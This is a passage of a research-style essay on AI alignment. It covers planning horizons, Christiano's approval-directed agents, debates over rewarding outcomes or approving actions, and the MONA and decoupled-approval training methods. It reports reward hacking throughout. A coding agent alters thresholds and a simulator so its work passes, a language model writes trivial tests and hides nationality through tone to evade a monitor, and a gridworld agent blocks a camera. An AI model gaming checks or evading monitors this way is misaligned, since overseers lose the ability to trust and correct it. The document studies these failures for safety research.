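R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that are optimal at discount γ under at least one set of transitions. The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The term after it is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

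The table shows the results for ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ_eval = 0.9 and 95% confidence, with N set to its maximum of 1,024.

| Planning discount γ | Cost of short sight | Cost of model error, n = 2,500 | Total | Cost of model error, n = 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

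With 2,500 samples the shorter horizon of γ = 0.8 has the best guarantee, and with 10,000 the full horizon does. No policy can earn more than 10 in this task, so a bound of 10.4 guarantees nothing. The formula is very pessimistic, but it shows which way the best horizon moves as the number of samples grows.

A planner that looks further ahead using an estimated model can overfit to the model's errors. Consider a task with 1,024 possible policies. When the discount factor γ is 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 policies can be optimal, depending on the model, so the planner has many more ways to pick one that only looks good because of an estimation error. In simulations on random tasks of this size, with 2 to 20 samples per action and state, the value predicted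 by the estimated model kept rising with γ, while the true value rose and then fell. More data moved the peak in true value to a higher γ. Overoptimization of a learned reward shows the same pattern, although here the rewards were correct and only the model was wrong.

If the model is accurate, a short planning horizon saves computation but can't improve the plan. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines which features of the rewards and transitions keep the loss from a short horizon small.

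### Why a long horizon can win

The opposite problem arises when the system can look ahead accurately but has a poor estimate of what happens afterwards. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, consider a learner with an estimate V̂ of the value of each state, for example one fitted to an expert's demonstrations. If V̂ equals the optimal value, looking one step ahead is enough. If it is wrong by ε, there are tasks in which one-step greed loses an amount proportional to

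γε/(1 − γ)

The loss can be this large because a small error can reverse the order of two actions in state after state. A learner that looks k steps ahead instead chooses its actions to maximize

(discounted rewards over k steps) + γᵏ · V̂(state after k steps)

The estimate now affects the choice only through the last term, so each stretch of k steps can lose at most about γᵏε. Every later stretch counts for γᵏ times as much as the one before, and adding them up gives a total loss proportional to at most

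γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9 and constants ignored, the loss is 9ε for one step of lookahead, 1.4ε for five and 0.5ε for ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. Looking further ahead can also let the learner do better than the expert whose values it started from, while acting greedily one step ahead on an imperfect estimate may not improve on the expert by much.

Sun and colleagues assume that the k steps are right, whereas Jiang and colleagues assume that the rewards are right but the transitions aren't. A designer with a good simulator and doubtful judgments should therefore look further ahead, and less far in the opposite case. The right distance can also vary within a task. The system in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the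 model is more reliable, which helped it learn more efficiently than the baselines.

### Horizons in learned world models

Recent work on world models, which are networks that predict the consequences of actions, shows how short the useful horizon can be. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) controls simulated robots using model predictive control. It samples sequences of six actions, scores each by adding the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the final state, and improves the sequences over several rounds. The researchers changed only the number of steps in each plan, using models that were already trained. The table shows the average returns for each plan length.

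| Task | 6 steps | Best horizon | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Twenty-step plans took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long to compute as six-step plans and did 9% to 86% worse on three of the four tasks. The paper attributes this to prediction errors that build up along the plan. On the finger task, the model's squared error rose from 0.72 at three steps to 11.55 at twenty. But the planner had to search a much larger set of sequences with the same number of samples, so weaker search may explain some of the drop in performance.

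Better predictions don't always give better plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a model called LeWorldModel on a simple task where a dot must reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three versions of the model. Prediction error is scaled so that guessing that nothing moves scores 1. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, and far goals 100.

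| One-step prediction error | Near goals reached, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Models with higher one-step accuracy succeeded more often on near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best on far ones. Choosing a model by its one-step accuracy would therefore have been a mistake for far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models finished further from far goals on average than a policy that moved at random, because they kept overshooting. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to larger movements, but did not test this. The difference could instead be due to context, since the least accurate model used one frame and the others used three. Each model came from a single training run, and each result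 covers only 50 episodes.

### When planning pays

Planning should help most in new situations, where a system has no reliable habits to follow. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then giving it unfamiliar ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move; beyond that, performance dropped sharply. With a perfect simulator, search helped more, especially for systems trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Search still relied on the policy and value networks to choose which moves to explore and evaluate the results, and both had been trained only on the original mazes.

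The case for planning is clearer when the goal changes. A planner can use the new rewards at once, just as it can use a corrected reward model, while a system with learned advantages keeps choosing actions according to the old goal until people judge the actions again.

An assistant faces a related problem when it doesn't know what its user wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a person build structures in Minecraft. The assistant has to infer the person's goal from their actions, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, so that the search can account for uncertainty about the goal. The assistant outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without a planner, and in a study with human participants it reduced the number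 of actions they needed to finish a building. The comparison with reinforcement learning is better evidence of the value of search, because an imitator also differs from the planner in its training objective.

These gains depend on scores that are accurate for the actions a search examines. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's guided search with one that tried all actions equally, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. In the box-pushing puzzles, comparing the estimated values of every next move worked much worse than following the policy without search, probably because the value network was least accurate on moves the policy seldom made. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had less of this problem because its labels covered every legal move in each position, including blunders.

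## The arguments over rewarding outcomes or approving actions

A planner relies on its scores for the actions it considers, and more capable systems will consider actions that nobody has labelled. Some researchers therefore want people to approve actions directly instead of scoring outcomes. Critics reply that the overseer then has to predict the consequences of each action, which is the hard part.

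### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because Hugh seldom has to actually rate an action, he can oversee many agents at once, and his imagined deliberation can last longer than would be practical for a real decision.

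Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur performs. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones. Christiano suggests raising this limit by giving Hugh computers and assistants, or by having him judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, the whole system could play far better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

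Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano recommends that Hugh approve only risks that make sense given what Arthur knows, and that the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose Hugh instead gives the right choice 0, a needless retreat −1 and crossing an unsafe bridge −1,000. Crossing then has an expected rating of −10 and turning back −0.99, so Arthur turns back. These ratings are advantages, and they work because they show how much worse a mistake is than the best action.

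Arthur could learn to predict approval from examples. Hugh rates some past actions, and Arthur picks the action with the highest predicted rating at the current step. Later ratings of other actions don't count, so Arthur gains nothing by making Hugh more generous in future. This protection is weaker if Hugh rates an action after seeing its effects, because the action could then influence its own rating. Christiano considers this version promising but wouldn't use it when the stakes are high.

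In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. He calls all of them act-based agents because they follow the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates this idea from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of algorithms Christiano proposed for building such agents, so a reader can accept the goal while doubting the method.

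### Why approval might be safer

Christiano's case depends partly on errors in a learned judgment staying small. He argues that a wide range of behaviours around the right one are good enough. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed or manipulated. If the overseer becomes apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent's work becomes careless too. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

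Another premise is that the overseer can correct the agent along the way. Suppose people tell an agent to shut down, but it believes it could help them more by continuing. An agent that maximizes good outcomes might count the shutdown as a loss and resist it, whereas an approval-directed agent shuts down if the overseer would approve of that.

Finally, nobody has to write down a complete goal. In an example from Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows. Judging a whole future would require knowledge that nobody has. The agent doesn't need a fixed theory of rational choice either, since the overseer can reject any repugnant action that follows from such a theory.

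Comments on the Arbital essay dispute the premise about small errors. Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, that a system that predicts human judgments might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the utility wrong, and kill its users. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction about people, so the question is how easily a machine could notice the mistake. Ryan Carey objects that actions close to the good ones may be safe if the system samples from the actions people would take, but not if it optimizes. The best-of-n results support Carey's concern, since using a reward model to pick the best of a few samples can help, while using the same model to pick from many can do harm.

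### How much information a safe outcome objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the mathematical case against rewarding outcomes. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores actions directly, as in imitation. A consequentialist objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also rewards every other way of getting a high score.

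A utility company might reward a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company can rule out this trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the average true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function chosen with no information. A capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world, which would probably be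 far worse.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the learned reward must contain to keep performance above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v + s/2)

I is the information, in bits, that the learned reward carries about the true one, and V is the safety threshold. v is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed reward function, and s is the standard deviation of that true reward. p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities.

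A toy case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose each outcome has a 0.1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, while a random policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time. A capable agent learns which outcomes are attainable and picks the one with the highest learned score. If that score is arbitrary, the outcome it picks is safe only 0.1% of the time.

Suppose we sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the scores before knowing which one, so the top-scored outcome in a typical group needs a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 50% takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits, per group. The groups are independent, so the total is at least about 4 million bits.

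That is only half a megabyte, but it would be half a terabyte if each outcome were attainable one time in a trillion, so whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues expect the coding agent to require far more data, because each outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions in case some are unattainable. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not directly on how long their descriptions are. It would reach terabytes only if safe records were almost unimaginably rare. If one record in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the records are.

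### What happens when scores generalize

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about one that lasts a second longer. Real reward models are useful because they generalize between similar cases, so this assumption matters a lot.

Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer. They divide outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The same bound then holds, except that p is the chance of reaching a cell instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because if actions have predictable results and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, reaching a cell is no easier than reaching any single outcome in it.

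The bound depends mostly on that second condition. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The agent can reach at least one of them about one time in 1,000, and the bound in the toy case falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. If some cell is always reachable, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps working normally, the bound is about 4 bits. The theorem shows that an outcome objective takes a lot of information to specify if safety doesn't follow broad, learnable categories. It doesn't settle the factual question of whether safety follows such categories, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

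The result also applies to a reward function that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead ask about uncertain outcomes and update its objective as it receives feedback, so the designer would have less to specify in advance. They also note that a system with frozen parameters might not be optimizing an outcome objective. Because the theorem covers only objectives over outcomes, it doesn't establish that a safe and equally useful objective over actions would take less information.

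Another theorem covers limited optimization under the KL-penalized objective. The reference policy chooses uniformly among the best policies available without information. If some of those policies can turn out better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, some learned reward and optimization strength improve on the reference policy's average. Fully optimizing that reward can still be catastrophic, so moderate optimization can do better than either none or full optimization, as in the earlier two-step example.

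The theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists, but not that a given reward model is suitable or that the gain is large. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task with 500 simulated labels, the true return fell from the start of the search. A designer still needs a way to tell whether to optimize a particular reward model at all.

### Approval is also a proxy

People want actions with good consequences, and approval is only a proxy for that. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers an agent whose overseer reviews a small fraction of its actions before it takes them. The agent chooses each action to maximize the approval it would get if the overseer reviewed it. The action with the highest approval might be one the overseer misunderstands, or one with a misleading but persuasive justification. In an extreme case, merely displaying the action could compromise the overseer's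 computer.

Christiano doesn't think these problems rule out the design. The agent can exploit only the overseer's view of an action, which gives it fewer opportunities than if it could exploit the whole future. Other AI systems of similar ability could point out misunderstandings or argue for rival actions, and slightly weaker ones could look for flaws in the review process beforehand. The agent could also choose its internal steps by approval, so that the overseer would reject a search for ways to mislead people. But he concedes that he would be more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

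The protection from judging single actions depends on what counts as an action. If a robot has ten motor commands, the overseer has ten actions to judge. If an action is a 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible messages, including many that no overseer has considered. Choosing greedily among them is as demanding a search as many kinds of multi-step planning.

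On Arbital, Christiano also discusses how to build the part of the system that finds the best-rated action. Building it may be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI, although a goal-directed agent needs such a part too. Designers could have the system choose every internal step for its effect on the approval of the final action, or they could give each step its own approval score. Christiano prefers separate scores where they are practical, but training might only approximate them crudely, and the system could then revert to choosing steps for their effect on the final score.

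### Agents that aim at a grader's output

Some critics object to grader-optimizers, their term for agents whose main aim is a high output from an evaluator. In their example, a mother wants her son to work hard. She could raise him to value working hard, or to value whatever she would rate as working hard. He would behave the same at first either way. But if he values her ratings, then as he becomes cleverer he notices that she rates plans more highly when they involve a teacher she likes. Eventually he looks for an argument so persuasive that she gives him a perfect rating for doing nothing.

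The critics object to what the trained agent aims at, not to the use of a grader in training. They accept that errors in approval should be manageable if the agent has only a few simple actions. But if an action can be as complex as several paragraphs of text, they expect a capable agent to find actions that fool the grader. They also think it is wasteful to build one component that looks for flaws and another that has to resist it.

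Defenders of approval reply that the comparison assumes the first child has turned out well. Training might instead produce a child who values difficult courses, takes harder and harder ones, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. An agent that directly values the wrong thing will pursue it just as hard. On this view, a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it, and it can examine the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan.

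The critics answer that an agent with its own values has no reason to look for errors in them, so slightly imperfect values may be tolerable. Defenders doubt that this removes the pressure to exploit those errors. An agent that values diamonds and wants to make them cheaply will have to decide whether slightly impure stones count, and its search for savings will push it towards counting them.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. The critics sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It proposes changes to a plan, predicts how many diamonds each version would produce, and keeps the better version. A defender asked why this isn't grader optimization, since the prediction works as a grade. The critics pointed to what the agent's training had rewarded, which also shapes the plans it thinks of, but conceded that they had no exact definition. Another participant separated two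 meanings of the term. Almost any agent does what its own evaluation favours, but not every agent thinks about how to raise the evaluation itself, as a hedonist thinks about pleasure.

The factual disagreement is over whether a robust grader or an agent with the right values is harder to produce, and both sides rely mainly on thought experiments. The measurements of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can move a model towards its grader's preferences even when nobody intends that, but they don't show whether a designer could reliably instil better values instead.

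### Whether approval requires the same foresight

Approval is useful in a long task only if the overseer can anticipate an action's effects. Critics of myopic training argue that relying on this foresight gives up a major strength of reinforcement learning. The designer of a Go program can reward winning and let the system work out which moves helped, but an overseer who approves moves has to know how good each one is. Similarly, an overseer who rates an agent's email as soon as it is sent has to predict the reply, which a designer using rewards could wait to see.

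The critics also show that any approval function can become a reward function with the same best behaviour. If M(s, a) is the approval of action a in state s, the reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(next state, next action)

In the two-step example with γ = 1, an accurate overseer rates Careful at 3 and Quick at 2. The best second step is worth 3 after Careful and 1 after Quick. The formula therefore gives Careful a reward of 3 − 3 = 0 and Quick a reward of 2 − 1 = 1, which are the original immediate rewards. A system may also have to look ahead to predict Careful's rating of 3, so training with a one-step horizon doesn't guarantee that the system plans only one step ahead.

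Defenders of approval accept this, but say their argument is about errors, and the formula doesn't show that errors in approval are as dangerous as errors in reward. By the same formula, random approval scores correspond to some reward function, yet nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to seek power. They give the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles because its reward function was flawed. A person judging its actions would not have approved of the circling.

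The critics reply that a person handing out rewards would have noticed the circling too. They imagine an overseer who approves of whatever should lead to more berries, including gaining power if that would help. Defenders expect the overseer to object once the agent tries to take over the world, but the critics point out that an equally attentive designer could penalize the attempt through the reward.

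Manipulation raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail avoids the propaganda, but may also be unable to judge plans that depend on details, such as the choice of bolts for a rocket.

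Defenders suggest that the overseer could watch a whole episode before rating each action in it. Whether this still counts as myopic depends on the definition, because the training algorithm passes no credit from later steps to earlier ones but the overseer does. Either way, a series of actions that misleads the overseer by the end can earn approval for every step.

The main factual disagreement is whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Defenders of approving actions think they can, because people usually rely on habits and rules. For instance, most people reject killing one person to give the organs to five others, and they don't calculate the results first. Critics expect this to fail for strategies that nobody has seen before, where estimating consequences may be the only way to judge. People gave feedback with useful foresight when they trained the simulated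 car to build up speed by driving away from its goal, but they understood the task. The chess network that judged moves without searching learned its foresight from an engine that searched.

Both sides mostly assume an overseer more capable than the agent, perhaps because AI systems help with the judgment. Arbital treats providing such an overseer as an open problem, because the overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows to guide it well, and practical training might allow only a week or so of assisted thought about a decision. Christiano's essay on act-based agents is more hopeful. It accepts that an overseer may need days to assess what an agent decides in seconds, as long as the overseer can eventually understand the decision. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test part of this dispute experimentally by combining short-sighted training with far-sighted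 approval.

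## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Reinforcement learning can give a system foresight in two ways. The algorithm can pass credit from later rewards back to earlier actions, or an overseer can give higher rewards to actions that look useful for the future. The algorithm may reinforce strategies that nobody understands, including ones that exploit a flawed reward, whereas the overseer mostly reinforces what makes sense to them. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to keep the overseer's foresight without passing credit back from later rewards. MONA turns the idea of an approval-directed agent into a training method.

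MONA is meant for systems whose harmful plans an overseer might not recognize. Designers usually correct the reward after they notice reward hacking, which fails if nobody notices. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward can make matters worse, because a capable system may learn to evade the monitor.

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose the action that maximizes

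r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

possibly with a discount. MONA trains it to maximize

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

In the two-step example from the first section, ordinary training favours Quick followed by the overrated odd action, because their learned rewards total 6, against 3 for Careful. Suppose the overseer hasn't thought of the odd action and gives Careful an approval of 3 and Quick an approval of 1. Adding the immediate rewards gives 0 + 3 = 3 for Careful and 1 + 1 = 2 for Quick, so MONA teaches the system to pick Careful. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the odd action as harmful. But if the system reached the state after Quick for some other reason, it would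 still take the odd action, which earns 5 immediately.

Taking the odd action in that state is single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high return through at least two steps that are all needed and not enough on their own. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect and less harmful, because a single action gives a system less opportunity to mislead its overseer, tamper with a sensor, or reach situations that no person has experienced. This holds only if the designer makes the steps small enough to evaluate.

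If approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA's objective is the action's Q-value, and taking the action with the highest Q-value is optimal. If approval instead reflects the reward a particular expert would earn from the next state onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the example, an expert who picks Careful half the time averages 2.5. Approval based on that expert's values is 3 after Careful and 1 after Quick, so the trained system always picks Careful and earns 3, while a perfect imitation of the expert would average 2.5.

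### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues express the safety argument as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something the training objective counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the paths have the form

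action → current state → later states → later rewards

so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step onwards. Under MONA, the only paths are

action → current state → current reward or approval

and the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It gains nothing by disabling a sensor now so that it can collect more reward later.

The current approval is still on the list, so the agent has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. A model could acquire long-term goals in some other way and choose a single action that commits its later selves to them.

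### Two tests with language models

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback, but ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first, while MONA rewarded each step separately.

In the programming task, the model first turned a written problem into ten tests, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not asked whether they covered the problem. The code's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

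After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced a strong exploit. Asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. It also sampled the exploit during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

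It is not entirely clear why MONA avoided trivial tests. In a 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan raised the objection that a trivial test is still correct and should score as well as a thorough one. Lindner, who worked on the study, replied that the rater probably favoured thorough tests slightly despite its instructions, much as a person would find ten identical tests strange. The researchers did not test a rater that judged correctness alone. With such a rater, MONA would give the model no incentive to start or stop writing trivial tests, so the outcome would depend on the model's initial behaviour.

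The other task was to assess invented loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality, a protected attribute, always predicted the correct label, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

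MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training went well above it without triggering the monitor, because the summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but not the MONA model's.

The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality and that this tendency shaped what it explored in training.

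### One dial from failure to exploitation

The third test used a small gridworld, where longer tasks are easier to study. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. It can earn more by first pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushing both boxes into the hole. This takes extra steps, but the reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 steps, and an episode lasts only 50.

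The researchers used the future reward that a well-behaved policy would earn from the next state as the approval. That policy pushes in only one box, so blocking the camera doesn't increase its future reward and earns the agent no extra approval. The researchers then varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized before relying on approval, and how much random noise the approval contained.

| Optimization horizon | Accurate approval | Noisy approval |
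|---|---|---|
| One step | Intended behaviour | Often fails to finish the task |
| Intermediate | Intended behaviour, until the exploit comes within reach | Intended behaviour becomes more common |
| Long | Blocks the camera | Blocks the camera |

If the horizon is too short for the quality of the approval, the agent is incompetent, and if it is long enough to connect blocking the camera with the later reward, the agent exploits the flaw. Noise in the approval raises the shortest workable horizon, because the agent has to make up for bad advice by looking further ahead, but it hardly changes the longest safe one. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the exploit took more steps, longer horizons became safe. A designer who doesn't know what the exploit is can't know the longest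 safe horizon in advance.

Lindner regards random noise as fairly harmless because it is unlikely to favour the steps that set up an exploit. A systematic bias in the overseer's judgment could be more dangerous. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided the exploit better than with very noisy approval.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step picks the first path, which has the higher total. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and picks the second, and one that counts all three picks the first again. An agent can also start a long exploit by accident if its first steps give high rewards. This is why Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out long exploits.

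A further experiment with PPO started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA's safety in the gridworld therefore doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the exploit, at least when approval is accurate.

### Why simulated outcomes brought the exploit back

An overseer could try to improve approval by checking what an action would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the language model, which made the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

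The approval had reintroduced the reward for the outcome, much as it would in the two-step example if the overseer relied on the odd action's score of 5 when rating Quick.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of setting approval from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
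| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans whose value the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can use any exploit that works in the simulator |
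| Lets the agent finish in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments.

The risk is greatest when the overseer has partial foresight, enough to see that a plan will produce a good-looking result but not that it does so by bad means. For example, an overseer might approve a company structure because it looks profitable, without realizing that the profits will come from misconduct. Filan points out that an overseer who foresees nothing of an exploit won't reward it, and one who fully understands it will reject it. Lindner accepts that plans like the company structure could earn the highest approval, but thinks training is unlikely to find them because their opening steps would usually look odd to the overseer.

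### Replacing ideal approval with a learned approver

The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that already solved the task. A real overseer would probably have to train a model to predict approval, and that model would make mistakes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test learned approval. The first two rows below come from data released with the original study, and the last is Heath's best run with a learned approver.

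| Training | Exploited the flaw | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% doesn't establish that imperfect approval greatly reduces performance, because Heath's run lasted only 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original. The agent mostly failed at the task, with an average true return of −0.36, compared with about −0.5 for doing nothing for the whole episode. It may have avoided the exploit only because it couldn't carry it out, so the 0% is weak evidence of safety. Heath notes that with longer training the agent could learn either the task or the exploit.

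The learned approver also used information about exploits that might not be available in practice. Its score was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the exploit. Learning to predict the exploit requires examples labelled as exploits, but MONA is meant to work when nobody can identify them. A more informative experiment would train the approver only on an overseer's forward-looking ratings and train the agent for the full million steps.

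### Rating a different action from the one taken

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to corrupt the approval it is about to receive. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and the overseer rates the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

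Suppose Work deserves a rating of 1 and Tamper a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action taken, Work gets 1 and Tamper gets 10, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the system separately draws one action to take and one to ask the overseer about, choosing each option half the time. Work is then rated 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and Tamper is rated 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so Work keeps its true lead of 1.

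In general, if δ is the true rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and k the action rated, the average update is

E[(δ + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so only the true ratings affect the average update. Factoring out E[c] requires the corruption to be independent of which action the overseer rates.

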